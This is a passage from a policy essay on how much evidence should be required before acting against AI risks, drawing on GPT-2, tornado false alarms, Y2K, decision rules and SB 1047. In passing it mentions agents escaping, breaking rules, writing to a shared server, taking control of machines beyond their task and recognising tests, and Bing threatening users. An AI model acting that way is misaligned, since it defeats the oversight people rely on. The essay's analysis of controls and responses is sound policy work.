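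### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a text for several paragraphs, but at first published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and phishing. Journalists shortened this to "too dangerous to release" in headlines.

OpenAI then published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the experiment, says the gaps gave OpenAI time to study each version's risks before releasing the next. In August OpenAI said that misuse of the version it had just released, or a partner's findings, could still change its decision about the full model.

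Holding the model back did not keep the technology secret for long. Several researchers reproduced it in whole or in part, according to CSET, and one announced that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI. In August two recent Brown University graduates released a model of the same size. When OpenAI released its own in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

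The direct harm was small, a nine-month delay for a model with few practical uses. Critics at the time were more concerned about openness. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and stopping other scientists from checking its work.

Sceptics now cite GPT-2 as proof that AI companies exaggerate. Jack Clark, who handled policy at OpenAI in 2019 and later helped found Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that many of the misuses OpenAI predicted had eventually arrived, but with later models and later than he had expected. He said this had made him warier of policies built on confident predictions.

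### Do people stop listening?

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. The National Weather Service issues thousands of warnings a year, so researchers can test whether false alarms make people less likely to respond.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. For each tornado, they calculated the share of recent warnings in the area that had been false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more, after controlling for other influences such as the tornado's strength.

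Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents did not know this share and overestimated the warnings' accuracy. Surprisingly, those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

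Both findings could be right. Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries, which matter most, but places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons the data don't capture. Lim and colleagues asked people directly, but people may not behave as they report. In another regional survey, published in 2015, Ripberger and colleagues found that people who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and that those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would shelter. Respondents held missed tornadoes against the service as well as false alarms, so an agency cannot protect its reputation simply by warning less.

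Tornado forecasters have nevertheless become less willing to issue warnings. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons said in 2017 that their skill had not changed in recent years but they were using "a higher threshold for warning", so they were raising fewer false alarms and missing more tornadoes.

Responding to a tornado warning means spending a few minutes in the basement. Officials who have spent money and political capital on a false alarm may be less forgiving. Neustadt and Fineberg report that when the government proposed a modest flu vaccination programme in 1978, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". This is only an anecdote, but officials would need the support of people like these to act on the next warning.

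### When nothing happens

An uneventful outcome doesn't prove that a warning was mistaken. The 1979 alarm was wrong because it showed missiles that did not exist, which a working system would not have done. Making swine flu vaccine in March 1976 is better described as a reasonable precaution that turned out not to be needed. If the chance of a pandemic was 10 per cent, officials who prepared for ten such threats would expect to waste their effort nine times. Judging them by the outcome alone would encourage later officials to wait for certainty.

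A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs in advance. The consultancy Gartner had estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who led Y2K repair work for Deloitte, argues that little went wrong because engineers had found and fixed the dangerous faults. Some faults they missed did harm. For example, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

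The Australian economist John Quiggin considers much of the Y2K spending a waste. He points out that countries and small businesses that had done little fared about as well as those that had done a lot, and thinks organisations could have repaired most systems after they failed. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because late starters often relied less on computers and could install software that others had already paid to fix. Both men are probably partly right. It made sense to check power stations and hospitals in advance, but an office could have waited and fixed its invoices if they printed the wrong date.

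The same comparison suggests that GPT-2 was not yet capable of causing a wave of fake news. No wave followed when outsiders released their own version, as it should have if OpenAI's caution had been preventing one.

### What a false alarm about AI could cost

The most obvious harm from acting on a false warning is delay. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths a form of murder. His accusation assumes that the benefits are certain and the dangers negligible, but he is right that delay can do harm. The imaginary council described earlier raised 26 false alarms in ten years. If each one stopped all progress for two weeks, they would hold AI back by a year in total. If each led only to an extra test while other work continued, the delay would be far smaller.

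A warning that proves wrong could damage the credibility of people who didn't issue it. Neustadt and Fineberg expected CDC itself to survive the swine flu affair, and thought the affair would do the most harm to the next new idea in preventive medicine. Many warnings about AI come from the companies that sell the models, and a warning that a model is dangerously capable can also advertise it. If several such warnings prove wrong, the public may also stop believing independent researchers.

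A company that stops for a false alarm may also lose ground to competitors that carry on. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause for this reason. The same fear applies between countries, though Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that Chinese developers were too far behind for regulation to end the United States' lead. They wrote before the powerful Chinese open-weight models that now worry Easterly appeared. A short pause for every American developer would at least avoid rewarding the least careful of them, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

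Emergency measures can last much longer than the alarm that produced them. Congress authorised the use of force against Iraq in October 2002, and the authorisation remained law for more than two decades after investigators had failed to find the suspected weapons of mass destruction. In 2020 the Trump administration cited it to justify killing an Iranian general. Secrecy makes such measures harder to end. After 9/11 the National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls, and the public learned its full extent only from a leak in 2013. The following year, the government's privacy board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

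Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations would concentrate power and leave society less resilient, because fewer people could build defences. Their argument is weaker against a brief restriction than a permanent one. A law that gave officials emergency powers over AI could therefore make each order expire after a few weeks unless they published fresh reasons for keeping it and sent any classified evidence to a court or congressional committee.

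## How much evidence should be required before acting?

The evidence required should depend on how burdensome the action is and how much harm it would prevent. A faint sign of danger can justify keeping records or running another test, while withdrawing a model that many people use requires much stronger evidence. People who want earlier action on AI and people who want firmer evidence could agree on most of this. They still disagree about dangers nobody has seen before, and about whether developers must show that a model is safe or officials must show that it is dangerous.

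### A simple rule

A simple rule is to act when the probability of the danger exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. Suppose an attack by an escaped agent would do $200 million of damage, and a precaution would prevent $100 million of that. If the precaution costs $1 million, it is worth taking when the probability of an attack is above 1 per cent ($1 million divided by $100 million). If it costs $20 million, the probability has to be above 20 per cent.

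Only 3 per cent of the imaginary weekly council's alarms were real, so a single alarm would justify the $1 million precaution but not the $20 million one. Over ten years the council would raise about 27 alarms and have an 80 per cent chance of catching the one real danger. Taking the $1 million precaution after every alarm would cost about $27 million and prevent $80 million of damage on average. Taking the $20 million precaution each time would prevent the same damage but cost more than $500 million.

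If a new test confirmed the alarm, the probability of a real danger would rise to about a third, which is high enough to justify spending the $20 million.

The result also depends on whose losses people count. If a developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, the $1 million precaution would save it at most $10 million, so it would wait until the probability reached 10 per cent. *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock's essay on preparing governments for advanced AI, argues more generally that markets handle such harms to outsiders poorly.

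### Where the rule breaks down

Often nobody knows the probability of harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who call estimates of the risk from human-level AI "not meaningful" because there is no past data to check them against. One response is to work out the probability at which a precaution becomes worth taking, then ask whether anyone would defend a lower estimate. Someone who puts the danger at 3 per cent and someone who puts it at 30 per cent should both accept a precaution that is worth taking at 1 per cent. This doesn't always work, because estimates can fall on both sides of the threshold. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' and experts' median estimates of extinction risk were on opposite sides of 1 per cent.

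The rule also gives strange results when the possible loss is enormous, such as human extinction, because even a tiny, speculative probability can seem to justify almost any expense. Winter and Bullock come close to accepting this when they argue that, if governments take seriously the chance of an upheaval as large as the Industrial Revolution, virtually anything that slightly improves the outcome is worth paying for. They avoid extreme conclusions by recommending only measures that barely burden companies. Without such a limit, an opponent could use the same reasoning to rule out any slowdown by imagining a plague that only a more advanced AI could cure.

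The action itself can do harm, as the swine flu vaccine did. Withdrawing a model that is good at finding software flaws would also take it away from people who use it to fix those flaws. That harm should be weighed against the danger, and it may be just as uncertain.

Finally, a precaution may prevent less harm than it seems to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. If attackers could do 80 per cent of the damage without a particular model, restricting it would prevent at most $40 million of the $200 million loss. A restriction costing $20 million would then be justified only if the probability of the attack were above 50 per cent.

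### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land. An owner can preserve the land now and build later, but can't restore the wilderness after building. Arrow and Fisher showed that if people will learn more over time, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, called option value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

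Publishing an open-weight model is a similar decision, because the developer can't recall the copies. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and publishing it would bring $30 million of benefits if it is harmless but do $200 million of damage if it is dangerous. Publishing now is worth $7 million on average (90 per cent of 30, minus 10 per cent of 200), so it beats never publishing. But if three months of testing would settle the question and reduce the benefits to $27 million, a developer that waited, and published only if the model proved harmless, would gain about $24 million on average. The simple rule compares only acting with not acting, so it leaves out the option of deciding later.

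Option value can also be a reason for governments to hold back. A permanent law is hard to repeal, so officials who expect to learn more soon may do better with a temporary order.

Waiting has this value only if someone gathers evidence in the meantime and can still act on it later. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to start building expertise, testing capacity and secure ways to share information before they decide whether to regulate. They say this would cost taxpayers money but hardly slow companies down. It would be a cheap way to keep options open, though people who distrust government may worry that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them.

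### The case for firmer evidence

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should guard against serious dangers without waiting for scientific certainty. Governments adopted a mild version at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, agreeing that a lack of full certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions would forbid an activity until its supporters showed that it was safe.

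The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version gives no guidance, because both acting and not acting carry risks. Banning a new drug protects some patients from side effects but leaves others untreated, so anyone who applied the principle consistently would have to reject both the drug and the ban. Sunstein thought people found the principle helpful only because they overlooked some of the risks. He accepted a narrower version for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as officials also considered the harm their precautions might do. His criticism therefore applies more strongly to a ban on AI development than to Easterly's council, which would only have to make some decision before the evidence was complete.

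The best-known political argument about evidence and AI was over SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut these models down, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the bill, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. They also feared that the bill would make American companies less competitive.

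Newsom vetoed the bill, which would have restricted what companies could release, that September. He said that any approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science, and complained that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. But he agreed with its author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, which would produce evidence by requiring companies, for the most part, to disclose what they are doing.

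Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for holding back in *AI as Normal Technology*. They say that reducing uncertainty should be a leading goal of policy, and that governments should rely mainly on resilience to deal with catastrophic risks. Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, a hospital with tested backups can recover from an attack whether a criminal or an AI agent carried it out. They fear that drastic measures to control a superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

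*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) accepts that precaution is sometimes right, but argues that restricting people because of a harm that has not yet happened needs a stronger justification, especially when a less restrictive remedy is available. This is a sensible test for any proposed restriction. But resilience, as an alternative to restriction, has limits. It takes years to build, and although a society can restore its computers from backups, it can't bring back people killed by an engineered disease.

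The Trump administration's case for restraint concerns responsibility and competition more than evidence. In early October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed "alarmism without solutions" from some of the AI community, as Stan reported in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026). He said the companies had to manage the risks themselves. Asked about executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), these executives increasingly doubt that any company can safely slow down alone.

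In May, Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent was privately alarmed at how slowly the government was working on AI. Stan also reported that the United States planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents.

Jay Clayton, who leads the president's AI task force, said in October that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Hindustan Times. Under the decision rule, that risk adds to the cost of slowing down. Suppose halting a model costs $20 million and carries a 10 per cent chance of losing a technological lead worth $100 million. The expected cost is then $30 million, and the probability of danger must exceed 30 per cent, instead of 20, to justify a halt. Clayton's argument is much weaker against running another test or reporting to the government, since neither has to delay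 anyone. He seems to agree, because in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) he says the government must make AI companies address the harm they cause and must stay informed without holding developers back.

### The case for earlier action

Casper and colleagues argue that governments that demand too much evidence before regulating may never get it, because companies control much of what outsiders could learn. When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in 2023, it sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Fear of lawsuits may also stop companies from creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms against recording dangers in writing.

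Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, much as food law bans some ingredients. Process regulation controls how developers go about their work, for instance by requiring them to document it, much as food law requires nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues concede that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they say it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules would help produce the missing evidence.

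They list 15 measures of this kind, including registering advanced models, commissioning outside risk assessments, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety. California has since required some of the others.

They also compare demands for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which funded research that cast doubt on the dangers of their products. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". These cases show that an industry can abuse a reasonable demand for evidence, but not that every such demand is dishonest. Bommasani and colleagues cite the same history but stress that AI companies may not share those industries' motives. The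 comparison has also become less apt, because by September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

Process rules can have a larger downside than Casper and colleagues allow. They call the burden of registration practically negligible, and say that if the information later leads to restrictions, that will be because people found it persuasive. But officials can misread the information, for example by mistaking fuller reporting for worse behaviour, and impose restrictions for a bad reason.

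In the California report, which Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047, Bommasani and colleagues say that good evidence includes simulations, tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with past technologies, as well as harm that has already happened. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. The comparison is limited, because physicists understand nuclear explosions much better than anyone understands advanced AI.

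Their evidence on AI is more persuasive. In the months after the veto, one OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Neither event was a catastrophe, but they made it harder to argue that there was little evidence.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice between acting too early and waiting too long the "evidence dilemma". Its writers take no position on what governments should do, and they come from both sides of the dispute. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor contributed, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. The report also illustrates the problem, because it appeared in February 2026 and covered research published before December 2025, so it could not cover the break-ins of the following months.

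### A ladder of responses

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, since both think that a government needs better evidence for a drastic measure than for a modest one. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues criticise the article and complain that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to industry, which is a reason to read it carefully.

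Criminal law already works this way. In the United States, the police need only reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, but they need stronger grounds to make an arrest, and a jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt before it convicts. A similar ladder for AI could look like this:

| Step | Evidence that would justify it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the agents' transcripts and logs | Any significant event that staff can't explain | After 90 days, unless investigators still need them |
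| Run more tests, preferably with outside testers | A sign that remains unexplained after a first look | On a date set before testing starts |
| Notify people who may be at risk | A credible sign that an agent has reached, or could soon reach, their systems | After a follow-up notice that tells them whether the danger was real |
| Limit what the agents can reach | Repeated attempts to break the rules, or one near miss | After 30 days, unless a new test shows the same behaviour |
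| Delay a release or restrict some capabilities | A fresh test that confirms a serious danger | After 60 days, unless officials present new evidence |
| Halt or withdraw the whole model | Strong evidence from independent sources, and no milder step that would work | After 14 days, unless a court or independent panel agrees to an extension |

The periods are only illustrations, but fixed end dates would make officials justify renewing a measure, which nobody had to do for the swine flu programme. A developer could withhold evidence until the measure expires, so the measure should continue automatically if the developer refuses access to its records or models.

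A ladder would also give staff options between stopping a test and letting it run. After the alert on 27 June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff could have let the test continue but kept the agents from writing to the shared server. According to National Law Review, the October federal guidance recommends a control of this kind, in which developers let agents reach only approved network addresses, through a gateway that staff monitor.

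A step's place on the ladder should depend on how much disruption it causes rather than on its name, since "halting" could mean pausing one training run for an afternoon or withdrawing a product from millions of users. Pausing one run causes so little disruption that a single alert can justify it, and the developer can resume the run if the alert was false. If an attack is already under way, officials should be able to skip the lower steps.

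The administration could accept the lower steps without changing its position on competition, and Clayton has said that compulsory incident reports are under consideration. These steps would also help reduce uncertainty, as Narayanan and Kapoor want. If the steps were compulsory, Casper and colleagues would get most of the evidence they want. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same factual record.

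### Where the two sides still disagree

A ladder works only if a danger produces evidence before it does serious harm. Casper and colleagues doubt that this will always happen, and point out that the shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before breaking up on its tenth. Bengio and colleagues note that models that recognise tests add to the problem. People who want firmer evidence can reply that the same argument would justify restricting any new technology, because nobody can rule out a danger that produces no evidence. Better tests would resolve only part of this disagreement.

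The two sides also expect different amounts of warning. In his slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that AI will transform society "over decades" and considers preparations for catastrophic risks on track. Governments would then have time to climb the ladder one step at a time. Winter and Bullock think there is a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years. If they are right, a government that waits to draft emergency powers until it needs them will probably be too late.

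The hardest disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof at the top of the ladder. Developers know their models best and have most of the evidence, which is a good reason to make them show that a model is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic have both voluntarily accepted a version of this by adding safeguards when they could not rule out a danger. But no one can prove that a general-purpose tool will never cause a catastrophe, so a strict legal requirement to prove safety could amount to a ban. A compromise would be to shift the burden to the developer only after a specified warning sign, such as an agent taking control of a machine outside its task. The developer would then have to show that it had fixed that particular problem, which is much easier to prove.
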